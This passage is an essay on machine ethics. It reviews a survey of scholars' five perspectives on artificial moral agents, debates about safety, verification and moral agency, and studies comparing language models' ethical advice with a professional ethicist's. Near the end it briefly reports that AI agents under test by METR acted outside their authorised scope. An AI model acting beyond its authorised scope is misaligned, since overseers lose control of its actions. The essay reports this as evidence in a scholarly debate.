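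The agreement on statement 6 is even less solid, because participants disagreed about whose moral competence it refers to. A scholar in Perspective 1 took it to be the machine's and hoped that it would prevent some bad decisions in unfamiliar situations. A scholar in Perspective 4 explicitly took it to be that of the people we will have to rely on. Martinho and colleagues recognise that most perspectives require someone or something to be morally competent but differ on whether this should be the machine or its designer. This disagreement is close to the original dispute about whether to build AMAs at all.

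The support for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, looks firmer. One scholar in Perspective 2 argued that it would let a machine anticipate the consequences of what a person is doing and intervene before any harm is done. Others wanted it for smoother interaction or for detecting emotional harm. It is useful even to people who do not expect the machine to make its own moral judgements, which may explain why the sceptics rank it as high as anyone. The sceptics also accept statement 37, so even the scholars in Perspective 4, who deny that computers can be moral agents, do not seem to regard every future system as a simple tool.

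Statement 42 is the most likely to have dated. A scholar in Perspective 2 wrote that GPT-3, the much-hyped language model OpenAI released in 2020, had been a disappointment and had made them less optimistic about morally competent machines. A scholar in Perspective 1 thought that algorithms would need another technological leap before they came close to human judgement. These comments are about the systems of the time, but some objections in Perspective 4 are not limited to those systems, such as the claim that unexpected situations are hardly manageable by artificial means.

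Martinho and colleagues also mention some broad but not unanimous agreements. Most perspectives accept that AI systems in morally important settings are unavoidable, though this scores 0 in Perspective 5. Four of the five reject the claims that existing moral theories forbid the creation of moral machines and that a program without free will can never be an independent moral agent. Perspective 4 is neutral on the first claim.

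### Which topics divide them most

Martinho and colleagues see the clearest contrasts between Perspectives 1 and 2 on whether to develop AMAs, and between Perspectives 4 and 5 on moral agency. The correlations support the second contrast, since Perspectives 4 and 5 are the least similar pair. But the overall rankings of Perspectives 1 and 2 are more alike than those of Perspectives 1 and 4 or Perspectives 4 and 5.

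The researchers also call design "a fracturing topic", on which different perspectives favour different approaches, but the disagreement looks milder in the arrays. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five scores averages 4.1 places for design statements, compared with 5.8 for moral agency and 6.2 for both development and the future. The design statement on moral uncertainty is the main exception, with a gap of nine.

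Small gaps between the groups don't necessarily mean that the scholars agree about design. Many of these statements are near the middle of every group's ranking, which suggests that participants cared less about them or found them too technical. For example, a statement recommending virtue ethics as the framework for machines scores between −1 and +1. Another, which scores between −3 and 0, recommends the philosopher W. D. Ross's duties, each of which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Engineers looking to ethicists for a theory to program would get little help from any of the five groups.

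### Why the scholars disagree, according to the researchers

Martinho and colleagues suggest that the perspectives may differ because machine ethics has failed to become an applied ethic. An applied ethic, such as medical ethics, uses moral theory to address the practical problems of a particular field. AMAs were mostly intangible in 2020, and much of the literature discussed in the abstract what a consequentialist or virtuous machine would be like. Practical questions about AI came up in the fields where people used it, such as healthcare and transport, and the ethics adapted to the field. Writers on machine ethics often presented AMAs as outsiders with superior moral reasoning, who would advise or even lecture people with little regard for how a workplace such as a hospital already operates.

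On this account, Perspective 2 is a reaction to that failure. Practitioners see moral machines as unattainable and remote from their work, so they prefer checks and balances, either in policy or in the machine, such as a mechanism that lets a human operator take over. The proposed remedy is to design AMAs around the present norms, codes and stakeholders of the field where they will operate. Martins Martinho Bessa goes further in the abstract of the dissertation chapter and makes adapting to the field a condition for machine ethics to be accepted as an applied ethic at all.

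Another chapter of the dissertation provides some evidence of the gap between ethical theory and industry practice, at least for self-driving cars. It compares academic articles on the ethics of these cars with reports from the companies developing them. Both give priority to safety and cybersecurity. The trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one, dominates the academic articles. The companies do not discuss such dilemmas directly in their reports, although they allude to extreme situations in which a crash is unavoidable.

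This does not show that the gap causes the disagreement among ethicists, and Martinho and colleagues present their explanation as speculation. They surveyed people who publish on AI ethics and did not compare practitioners with theorists, so they cannot tell whether practitioners are especially drawn to Perspective 2. Some comments fit the explanation, however. One scholar in that group stressed that AMAs had only worked in limited laboratory tests, and another cited conversations with scientists and engineers when explaining why machines are far from replacing human judgement.

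The explanation works less well for Perspective 4. A successful care robot might persuade someone who thinks moral machines are impractical. It would be less likely to persuade someone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness or free will, because a robot could be useful without having either. Statement 14, which divides the camps most sharply, is also a claim about the nature of ethics. Practical success might weaken people's confidence in it, but a sceptic could always reply that the robot was not doing ethics.

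## Should machines be given morals, or only be verified as safe?

Five statements show how Perspectives 1 and 2 differ on whether anyone should build moral machines:

| Statement (shortened) | Perspective 1 | Perspective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technological progress requires artificial morality. | +4 | −4 |
| 2. Given the advances in AI, autonomous machines capable of ethical reasoning are unavoidable. | +5 | −4 |
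| 8. AMAs increase public trust in autonomous agents that act on people's behalf. | +4 | −1 |
| 12. We need safe and law-abiding machines rather than full ethical agents. | −3 | +3 |
| 32. The way to evaluate machines' moral performance is to verify transparency, accountability and predictability. | +2 | +5 |

In comments that Martinho and colleagues published, one scholar in Perspective 1 expected technology to keep ending up in moral situations, so "there should be some artificial morality to deal with that". Another pointed out that a machine that is safe and obeys the law can still discriminate by skin colour. A scholar in Perspective 2 wrote that ethical and social considerations should guide technological progress, which "can happen also without artificial morality".

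The sceptics and Perspective 1 both accept that AI systems in morally important settings are unavoidable, the sceptics slightly more firmly (+4, against +3). Perspective 1 also gives a positive score to verification, the idea that Perspective 2 is named after. The two groups disagree about whether a machine in such a setting needs moral reasoning of its own.

Philosophers and engineers had already argued about this in print. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined machine ethicists' reasons for building artificial moral agents (AMAs), found none of them convincing, and called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason ethically. Several of the survey's statements repeat those reasons almost word for word. Eight people who work on machine ethics or comment on it replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial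 Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), often disagreeing with one another. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, then defended AMAs for some uses but not others.

### Are moral machines inevitable?

The argument from inevitability is roughly that moral machines are unavoidable because robots will work in morally salient contexts, such as hospitals and wars, and any machine in such a context needs moral reasoning.

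Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept the first step but not the second. If "morally salient" covers any situation in which a machine might harm someone, and leaking personal data counts as harm, then phones, fridges and kettles would all have to become AMAs. If it covers only places like hospitals, the second step still fails, because a machine can be in a morally salient situation without anyone giving it a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home has to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their main example is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, where lives are at stake, and tells the operator the caller's risk of a heart attack, but the operator makes the decision.

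Fabio Fossa, one of the eight respondents, thinks Corti is the wrong example because it is not autonomous. Corti would be relevant if the emergency service had automated the operator's whole job. Fossa argues that if a task requires moral judgement from a person, automating all of it also hands the moral part to the machine. Society can ban such a machine, ignore the moral part, or build in some way of handling it. Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but they give the example of a self-driving car in an emergency, which has to brake or swerve before a person could take over.

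Fossa's point seems right, but it is much weaker than a claim of inevitability. It describes what follows if people choose to automate a task completely, and they can choose not to. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, compare AMAs with landmines and nuclear weapons, whose existence does not oblige any government to use them or invent better ones. Alan Winfield, who has built simple ethical robots, agrees with the critics that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable. Formosa and Ryan also concede that inevitability would not by itself be a reason in favour of AMAs.

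Even if the weaker claim is true, machines may not end up reasoning about ethics. Alejandro Rosas, another respondent, thinks engineers should probably program cars to follow the law in crash dilemmas and leave them to work out only the facts. The designers would then have made the moral choice in advance, and the car would be an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. Rosas thinks this approach will stop working once machines can learn about any subject and move around freely. Erica Neely similarly argues that a general-purpose machine will face many kinds of situations, including moral ones, and that it would be impractical for a person to step in each time. So the argument from inevitability is most convincing for general-purpose systems, which in 2019 were mostly hypothetical.

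### Would they prevent harm?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz, who holds that the only way to minimise harm to people is to build morally competent robots. They reply that we already know how to deal with dangerous machines. We put sensors on lift doors and guards on lawnmowers, and we keep chainsaws out of nurseries. They argue that if a moral machine is just a safer machine, its makers should call it safe, because the word "moral" invites people to believe that the robot cares about them. If it is more than that, the makers should explain how it differs.

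Formosa and Ryan argue that safety alone is not always enough. A robot designed only to be safe will avoid pushing you into a river but will not try to pull you out. A robot triage nurse with too little medicine has to decide whose safety matters more. A robot designed only for safety might also insist that a patient always take her medicine, although she has the right to refuse. In their view, even these situations call for an artificial moral agent only if handing the decision to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

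The refused medicine is perhaps the best of these examples, because better engineering cannot remove the problem. Even a perfectly capable robot has to do something when a patient says no. In contrast, better brakes make crash dilemmas rarer, and a faster robot can rescue more people. In Winfield's experiments, a robot guard tried to stop others from falling into a hole and could not always save everyone. Critics likewise said that the robot needed to be more capable, not more ethical.

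Adam Poulsen, who later worked on the 2020 survey, would build in safety first and allow moral decisions only within the limits it sets. He describes an autonomous wheelchair with sensors that stop it before it hits anything. To preserve their independence, an impatient user may take over the controls, but the wheelchair locks them out if they are about to hit something. This deals with much of the worry about danger, but the safety rules always take priority, even when they should not. In the same collection, Susan and Michael Anderson imagine a robot looking after a small child that rightly pushes him over, hurting him a little, to keep him from running in front of a car. A strict rule against hitting people would forbid this.

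None of these examples shows that AMAs would prevent harm overall, and most of the surveyed groups doubt that they would. The statement that developing AMAs prevents machines from hurting people scores negatively in four of the five perspectives, including Perspective 1 (−1). One scholar in that group remarked that an ethical machine might well hurt an attacker, and that we would want it to. So only a modest form of the harm argument holds, which is that safety features do not determine what a machine should do when safety conflicts with something else or when one person's safety conflicts with another's.

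### Trust and moral understanding

Scholars in Perspective 1 put more weight on public trust (+4) and on the hope that building moral machines will improve our understanding of morality (+5).

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find the argument from trust inconsistent with another common argument for AMAs, that complex robots need moral competence because nobody can predict what they will do. They think it is odd to expect people to trust an unpredictable machine. Formosa and Ryan largely concede that moral reasoning can reduce predictability. An ordinary bomb will explode unless it malfunctions, whereas a weapon with ethical constraints might not explode if it detects a child. A care robot might also deceive a patient with dementia for her own good. But people can come to trust a machine because they understand the principles it acts on. Formosa and Ryan conclude that trust counts neither for nor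 against AMAs in general, which is a much weaker claim than statement 8.

The argument from moral understanding is stronger. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason, which depends on emotion, circumstance and our evolutionary past. But people could still learn something about the theories. According to Formosa and Ryan, the Andersons claim that their earlier program MedEthEx extracted from experts' judgements a principle of medical ethics that no one had explicitly stated before. Even Perspective 2 has a mildly positive score on this point (+2).

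However, this is a reason to do research, not to build products, since a laboratory prototype would be enough. Winfield works on AMAs as a scientific question and remains sceptical about using them in the real world. The proposed moratorium covers only commercial robots, so he and the critics disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

Sison and Redín reject AMAs on deeper grounds, taken from Aristotle's ethics. They think both sides use the word "ethical" too loosely. A cash machine that pays out the right amount is reliable, not honest. A machine that represents moral rules explicitly is still following an algorithm, and it can choose the means to a goal but not the goal. On their view, winning at chess doesn't depend on what kind of person the player is, whereas the goal of ethics is to be a good agent in the whole of life rather than in a single task. They therefore agree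 with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that nobody needs AMAs, though they also welcome Formosa and Ryan's attention to context.

If they are right, no current machine should be called a moral agent. But an engineer could accept this and still build a care robot that weighs a patient's health against her right to refuse. Their argument is mainly about whether such a robot is a moral agent, and less about whether patients would be better off with it.

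### What verification would involve

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins roughly outline verification by asking whom or what the public is supposed to trust. If it is the algorithm, someone has to show how it works, what the developers decided and which alternatives they had. If it is the designers, they need a public code of conduct. If it is the development process, there have to be standards and certificates, as there are for fair-trade goods. These measures would mostly provide transparency and accountability.

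Predictability is harder. Robbins later proposed what he calls envelopment, which requires people to know a system's training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. A dishwasher is enveloped because it washes dishes inside a box and cannot hit anyone. Self-driving cars would need special zones with signs they can read in any weather, and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that everyone outside the zones would still be exposed to human drivers, whom they consider more dangerous. Even inside a zone, a car could suddenly break down in front of another.

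A more detailed checklist comes from Aijaz (2026), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, who lists five grounds on which an outsider could challenge an AMA:

- It violates an ethical theory, or accepted rules and guidelines.
- It relies on false, missing or biased information.
- Nobody can explain its decision.
- It produces results that nobody intended.
- People cannot correct or override it.

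Only the first item is specific to moral machines, and an inspector could check the other four on any AI system. The list includes no threshold for how serious a failure has to be, and Aijaz leaves whoever brings the challenge to assign the numbers.

Scholars in Perspective 2 see risks in giving machines moral reasoning. One warned that a wrong decision by an AMA could be disastrous and that malicious hacking was a serious risk. Another worried about responsibility and said that people already hide behind supposedly ethical technology, "a new tool in an old & shady business". Even Poulsen, who supports AMAs in care, would keep moral reasoning out of surgical robots, which might harm a patient if an ethical decision interfered with the operation.

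A machine without moral reasoning is also risky, because it can be predictably wrong. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has had a few drinks and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but the breathalyser in her car detects the alcohol and the engine won't start. They use the example to show how hard it is to say what counts as misusing a machine. The car would easily pass a test of transparency and predictability, but as Formosa and Ryan point out, it has no moral reasoning and cannot consider why she needs to leave.

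One can also want machines to be both given morals and verified as safe. The scholar who worried about hacking called verification critical to the success of even limited artificial moral agents (AMAs), and wanted thorough investigations of accidents and near misses. Winfield would require public consultation before anyone used an AMA, and then stricter oversight than for ordinary robots.

### The dispute in 2026

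In 2019 Winfield called the proposed moratorium premature, because nobody had begun to develop AMAs commercially. Developers now write explicit values into their models, as Anthropic does in its 2026 constitution for Claude. This supports Perspective 1 and is roughly what Neely and Rosas expected of general-purpose systems. A program that only plays Go can be restricted to one context, but this is hardly practical for an assistant that people ask about everything. The development does not show that moral machines were inevitable, since companies chose to build these systems, or that the values make them behave well. Supporters of verification can also use the published values as a standard for checking the model's behaviour.

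METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents under test had acted outside their authorised scope. This mainly supports Perspective 2, whose members want evidence that a machine is predictable before anyone relies on it. But it is a problem for van Wynsberghe and Robbins, because a test environment is a restricted context and the restriction did not hold. Someone in Perspective 1 could reply that a machine most needs good values when restrictions fail, but they would have to show that its values still hold in those cases.

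*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence about trust from consumers rather than ethicists. It distinguishes moral decisions from moral compliance, which means upholding rules that someone else has made. In the first experiment, 259 people read about a shoe company that had put either an AI system or an executive in charge of checking that its production was ethical. Those who read about the AI were slightly more willing to buy the shoes (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale). The effect also appeared for milk and T-shirts, and was larger for a bank (5.24 against 4.21). Participants thought the AI was less likely to have ulterior motives.

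The researchers then tested this explanation by telling some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put profit before ethics. The explanation predicted that the AI's advantage would disappear. This prediction failed, as the advantage stayed almost exactly the same, at about 0.3 points, although it was only marginally significant with these smaller groups. Nyilasy and colleagues suspect that people's belief in human self-interest was too strong for this information to overcome, which may be true.

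Their last experiment compared the two roles directly by asking 302 people whether an AI or a human would lead to more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 (human) to 100 (AI). The average was 46.9 for compliance, which is close enough to 50 to count as a tie, and 34.5 for decisions, which is clearly on the human side. So people accepted AI more readily for compliance, but they did not prefer it. Among those who considered the compliance role, 35% explained their answer by AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% for decisions. In the decision role, 52% said moral matters need a human.

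This fits statement 12 better than statement 8, since people seem more comfortable with a machine that follows the rules than with one that makes its own moral judgements. Supporters of AMAs could reply that applying moral rules to a supply chain already takes some moral reasoning. The experiments also measure only what people accept, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish from what is acceptable. For instance, people accept phones that track them. The company that chooses and configures an AI system has an interest in its own profits, even if the system has none.

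## Can machines be moral agents, and could they be better ones than people?

Perspectives 4 and 5 are the least similar of the five. Scholars in Perspective 4 think machines lack something that moral agency requires, while those in Perspective 5 expect logical machines to become better moral agents than people. Six statements show where each perspective stands:

| Statement (shortened) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
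|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33. Computers lack the conceptual understanding to make a moral assessment, so they cannot achieve moral agency. | −2 | −2 | −3 | 5 | −5 |
| 34. Programs have no free will, so they can never be independent moral agents. | −5 | −3 | −5 | 4 | −5 |
| 35. Artificial moral agency is a primitive form that falls short of full human moral agency. | 0 | 3 | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| 38. Human beings are not the only existing class of moral agents. | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
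| 39. People and AMAs do not differ essentially in moral agency. | −4 | −5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 41. Machines will be better moral agents than people, since they are free of irrationality, seduction and emotional turmoil. | −1 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 4 |

Perspectives 4 and 5 are ten places apart on statement 33, the largest gap the grid allows. No two perspectives are that far apart on any other statement. Statements 33 and 34 together account for more than a fifth of the total squared difference between Perspectives 4 and 5.

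Both groups hold milder views than their names suggest. The "human exceptionalists" slightly agree that people are not the only moral agents (+1). In the comments that Martinho and colleagues published, one of them saw no reason in principle why machines could not become full moral agents, although present and planned ones would not. The machine objectivists slightly agree that artificial moral agency is a primitive form of the human kind (+2), which is odd for people who expect machines to be morally better. They may mean that machines are primitive now and will improve. One of them wrote that computers certainly lack conceptual understanding today, but that nobody knows whether future computers will lack it too.

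### Understanding and consciousness

The philosopher Kenneth Himma set out conditions for moral agency in 2009. As Tolmeijer and colleagues report them, an agent is something that can have intentional mental states, such as the belief that a patient is in pain, and act on them. A moral agent can also choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules and apply them correctly in clear cases, though not necessarily in hard ones.

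This definition does not exclude machines just because someone made them. Himma points out that a being can be both natural and artificial, as a clone would be. But he claims that a moral agent must be conscious, and present systems do not seem to be conscious or to have intentional states.

One reason to think moral agents must be conscious is that they have to answer for what they do. We blame people, and sometimes punish them, partly because they can feel guilt and dislike being punished. If a program experiences nothing, deleting it after it has done harm is closer to scrapping a faulty lift than to punishing a criminal.

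Some scholars in Perspective 4 connect consciousness to understanding instead. One asked how a computer could have conceptual understanding if there is nothing it is like to be a computer. Another thought that people get the concepts they need for morality from empathetic experience, which computers lack. This is somewhat plausible, since someone who had never felt pain might learn to say that torture is wrong without grasping why. But people also understand harms they have never suffered. A childless doctor, for example, can understand what it means for parents to lose a child. So the argument suggests at most that moral understanding requires some relevant experience, and it leaves open how much a being could learn from other people's descriptions.

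A scholar in Perspective 3 replied that understanding is not supernatural. If materialism is true, human behaviour is not fundamentally beyond computation, and computers could come to understand things too. This argument assumes that a computer running the right program would understand things rather than just imitate someone who does, which the scholars in Perspective 4 dispute. One of them accepted that a programmer could produce behaviour that looks analogous to human moral behaviour, but denied that the machine would understand anything.

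### Is the right behaviour enough?

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a functional account of moral agency in 2004. On their view, whether something is an agent depends on the level at which we describe it, meaning which of its features we choose to observe. At a suitable level, an agent interacts with its surroundings, changes its state without an outside prompt, and adapts the rules by which it changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil, even if it has no inner life.

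Suppose a hospital program adjusts patients' drug doses. An engineer who reads every line of its code may see it as a mechanism that carries out instructions. A nurse sees only that it responds to patients, acts on its own and changes its behavior with experience, so it looks like an agent to the nurse. If it gives a fatal dose, it is the source of a serious harm, even if nobody intended or could have foreseen it.

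Floridi and Sanders then separate accountability from responsibility. In the passage that Tolmeijer and colleagues quote, an agent is morally accountable for something if the agent is its source and it is "morally qualifiable", meaning good or bad. To be morally responsible as well, the agent must have the right intentional states. The dosing program could therefore be accountable for the death without being morally responsible for it.

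Floridi and Sanders therefore disagree with Himma less than it seems. Himma says only beings with intentional states can be moral agents, whereas Floridi and Sanders apply that term more widely but say only such beings can be responsible. Their distinction between accountability and responsibility is useful when a machine does harm that is nobody's fault, because the hospital can still identify the machine as the source and correct it or switch it off. But "accountable" is a misleading word for this, because we normally expect an accountable person to explain herself and make amends. A company might also welcome the chance to call a program "accountable" to avoid being held accountable itself.

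Statement 36 expresses this worry in the claim that machines should not count as moral agents because people will use them to avoid responsibility. It scores +2 in Perspective 4 and +1 in Perspective 5, making it one of the few points about agency on which the two broadly agree. Scholars in Perspective 1 reject it (−3). One remarked that someone who teaches a household robot to behave exactly as they do is still responsible for it.

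The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a middle position on intentional states. He thought we may attribute beliefs and desires to a system whenever this helps us predict what it will do. We understand a chess computer better if we suppose it wants to win, whatever is going on inside it. If Dennett is right, some machines already meet the first part of Himma's definition. Others require the machine to have inner states that function as beliefs and desires do in a person. Whether a machine has such states is partly an empirical question, which engineers could in principle investigate without first settling whether the machine is conscious.

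### Different in degree or in kind?

In 2018, the philosopher Fabio Fossa divided the literature into continuity and discontinuity views. On a continuity view, people and artificial moral agents (AMAs) are moral agents of the same kind and differ at most in degree. On a discontinuity view, they differ in kind, and even a very sophisticated AMA is better understood as a tool.

Floridi and Sanders fit the continuity view fairly well. So does Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's scale, which rates machines by how autonomous they are and how sensitive they are to moral considerations. A child safety lock has a little sensitivity and no autonomy, and an autopilot has much more autonomy but hardly any sensitivity. Himma is harder to place because he applies the same conditions to people and machines, as a continuity view would, but present machines fail them completely.

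Statement 39 is close to a continuity view, and it has a positive score in none of the five perspectives. Even in Perspective 1 it is firmly rejected (−4), although so is the claim that moral agents need free will. A scholar in that group explained that AMAs lack important properties that people have. So someone can reject the free-will condition and still think that people and machines differ in kind. But the statement is in the present tense, so some participants may have been judging only the AMAs of 2020.

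Perspective 3 comes closest to continuity, because it is neutral on statement 39 and strongly rejects the claim that artificial moral agency is primitive (−4). One scholar in that group thought artificial moral agency could even become the paradigm of ethics, and mentioned Iain M. Banks's novels, in which human biology is an obstacle to a fairer society. On this question, Perspective 3 is more optimistic about machines than Perspective 5.

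### If people lack free will too

Four of the five perspectives reject statement 34. Of the published comments, eight argue against it. Three say only that agency does not depend on free will, or that the AMA debate can do without it. The other five compare machines with people. Martinho and colleagues summarise the comparison roughly as follows:

1. People are moral agents.
2. People do not have radical free will.
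3. So a being can be a moral agent without radical free will.

Radical free will, also called libertarian free will, is the power to make choices that earlier causes don't determine. The argument is valid, so if both premises are true, lacking this power doesn't disqualify a machine from being a moral agent. But the argument doesn't show that any machine is one, because a machine could still fail Himma's other conditions.

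Both premises can be disputed. Libertarians reject the second, and Martinho and colleagues note that a fair number of philosophers are libertarians. The researchers suspect that the agreement in their survey reflects the participants' background more than traditional philosophical ethics.

Someone who is sure that moral agency requires radical free will can conclude that, if people lack it, nobody is a moral agent. A scholar in Perspective 1 took this consequence as a reason to drop the requirement. That seems reasonable, since most of us are more confident that people are moral agents than in any theory of free will.

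The argument also does not address ordinary freedom. Compatibilists think that people can be free even if earlier causes settle everything they do, provided that they can consider reasons, act on them and change course when the reasons change. Sleepwalkers and spam filters lack this freedom. A machine might need it to be a moral agent, and people's lack of radical free will does not show that any machine has it. A scholar in Perspective 3 argued that the brain is a material object that performs computation, so a program could have free will under any definition that people satisfy. This claim is about possible programs rather than existing ones, and scholars in Perspective 4 would deny that computation is all that matters about the brain.

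Another difference is that machines have designers. A scholar in Perspective 3 replied that people have designs too, presumably meaning that evolution and upbringing shape us. But a company that builds a machine has interests of its own, and evolution has none. If someone secretly manipulated a man into wanting to rob a bank, we would put much of the blame on the manipulator. A machine whose maker has chosen its goals looks more like this man than like an ordinary person. However, parents also try to choose some of their children's goals, and we hold the children responsible once they grow up.

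Making radical free will a condition of moral agency also raises problems. A scholar in Perspective 4 held that an agent acts morally only if it could have acted immorally, and added that a random generator would not give a machine this ability, because acting immorally differs from acting randomly. The point about randomness is a good one, but it also applies to people. If nothing about a person settles which choice she makes, it is hard to see why the choice is hers and not an accident. So the free-will condition is a weaker basis for Perspective 4 than the claim about understanding.

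### Asking what to delegate

In 2020, Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe proposed setting these questions aside. According to Martinho and colleagues, the two would have the debate focus instead on how, and how much, machines should be involved in practices where people normally assume moral agency and responsibility. For example, a hospital would ask which patients its triage program may rank, when a nurse has to check the ranking, and who explains a mistake to the family, rather than whether the program is a moral agent.

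People who disagree about consciousness could agree on the answers. A scholar in Perspective 2 made a similar point in the survey, writing that free will in the metaphysical sense contributes little to the debate about artificial moral agents.

The old question still matters, though. Another scholar in Perspective 2 worried that replacing people would leave responsibility gaps even if the machines made competent moral decisions. Whether there is a gap depends on whether a machine can be responsible. A hospital can avoid the question by making a named doctor responsible for whatever the program does, but this is fair only if the doctor has the time and knowledge to overrule it. Behdadi and Munthe's approach is therefore most helpful where a person keeps real control, and less helpful when a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene.

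### Would a machine without emotions be morally better?

The idea that machines could surpass people morally is much older than the survey. The computer scientist James Gips remarked in the 1990s that few people live as moral saints but that a robot could. In 2001 the philosopher Eric Dietrich argued that people should build machines with the best of human nature and without its cruelty, and then make way for them. The Andersons, who later built GenEth, made the more modest claim in 2007 that people can get so carried away by emotion that they cannot follow their own principles, and that a machine would not have this weakness.

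Perspective 5 combines statement 41 with several related views. Its scholars favour using logic to encode machine ethics (+3) and reject the claim that machines need ordinary moral common sense (−4). They are the only group to think that developing AMAs prevents machines from hurting people (+4). One of them hoped that machines would make us better moral agents by giving us some distance from our intuitions, which are strongly influenced by social preferences. This scholar wanted machines to be instructors rather than advisers, to protect people's moral autonomy.

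Statement 41 is plausible for some human failings. A machine that allocates kidneys does not take bribes, favour relatives or become harsher at the end of a long shift. But the emotions that lead people to act badly also help them act well. Fear for a child makes a parent notice an open window, and guilt makes people apologise. A scholar in Perspective 4 suggested that these supposed weaknesses might be what drives people to act morally. Another, in Perspective 2, objected that the statement reduces ethics to rational decision-making.

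The Andersons answered that a machine need not have emotions as long as it takes people's suffering into account. This deals with part of the objection, since a care robot could detect that a patient is frightened and slow down without being frightened itself. Their answer is less convincing where the emotion is part of what we owe each other. A friend who visits after a funeral out of sympathy does something different from a friend who has calculated that a visit would help, even if both stay for an hour and say the same things.

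It is also unclear what "better" means when people disagree about ethics. MedEthEx, the Andersons' earlier program for medical dilemmas, learns from an ethicist's verdicts much as GenEth does. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the program needs one definite answer for each case, so it cannot learn from two ethicists who disagree. At best, it approximates what its trainer would advise. It might still be more consistent than its trainer, whose judgment can vary from day to day, but another ethicist could think its answers are consistently wrong.

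A person who follows a morally better machine does not necessarily become morally better. *Limitations of Computational Morality* discusses the hope that AI could help people overcome their psychological limits in moral matters. It cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks AI can more easily help people act as if they had some special intelligence than truly enhance them. Someone who always asks a program whether to keep a promise may keep more promises without learning much about why they matter.

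### Language models against ethicists

In 2020 nobody could test statement 41 properly, because no AMA could discuss whatever moral problem it was given. Language models can, and researchers have compared them with people several times. These models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including whatever bias and emotion it contains, so they are not the logical machines that Perspective 5 describes.

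In an early comparison, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing that GPT-4 had written some of them. They rated GPT-4's evaluations higher than those written by people, but the human writers were university students, so this was not a demanding standard.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, used a harder test, comparing GPT models with people, including a professional ethicist. In the first study, 501 raters found a GPT model's moral explanations more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than other people's. In the second, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people compared GPT-4o's advice with the philosopher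 Kwame Anthony Appiah's on 50 dilemmas from his *New York Times* column, The Ethicist. They rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance.

The raters were members of the public, who might miss a subtle mistake. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, therefore included a panel of academics and clergy, along with 69 business students and 100 people recruited online. They took 20 dilemmas from the same column, all published after GPT-4's release, so that the model could not have seen Appiah's answers. They also gave it one of his replies as an example of style. Participants did not know who had written which advice.

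Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale. GPT-4's advice scored only 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Others saw both pieces of advice and overall chose GPT-4's as more useful 57% of the time. The experts in this group chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were only 11 of them, and their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The study gives no sign that experts notice flaws in the model's advice that others miss, but it included too few experts to rule this out.

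In the main experiment, 642 people recruited online considered the same dilemmas. Before seeing any advice, they preferred an AI to a human expert in only 27% of cases. A second group read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled and chose the AI's in 47% of cases. A third group read them without labels and chose the AI's in 54%. The difference between the first two groups is hard to interpret, because the first group said whose advice they would prefer to receive and the second said which advice was more useful. The difference between the second and third groups is easier to interpret, because they read identical texts and the label alone lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points.

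On four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read the advice chose the AI less often than others did before reading it. These were among the less emotional dilemmas, such as whether one may move unattended beach gear, and Appiah had given clear instructions where GPT-4 was more abstract. If machines fail morally because they have no feelings, one might expect the AI to lose support on the most emotional dilemmas instead. Four dilemmas are not many, but they suggest that a model without feelings can still write acceptably about emotional subjects such as infidelity.

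Other studies examine the models' moral reasoning itself instead of its popularity. *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) compared answers from models and four non-experts with those of experts. The models' answers were generally closer to the experts' in wording and structure than the non-experts' were, but did not reproduce the experts' nuance and originality. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) claims that models identify morally relevant facts and weigh considerations at least as well as human experts. The models in the earlier study, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash, are now old, so the newer result probably applies better to current systems.

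### Why good advice is not yet good agency

A high rating shows that people liked what they read. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the models' apparent moral superiority to their style. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah, but acknowledge that participants judged the substance and the writing together.

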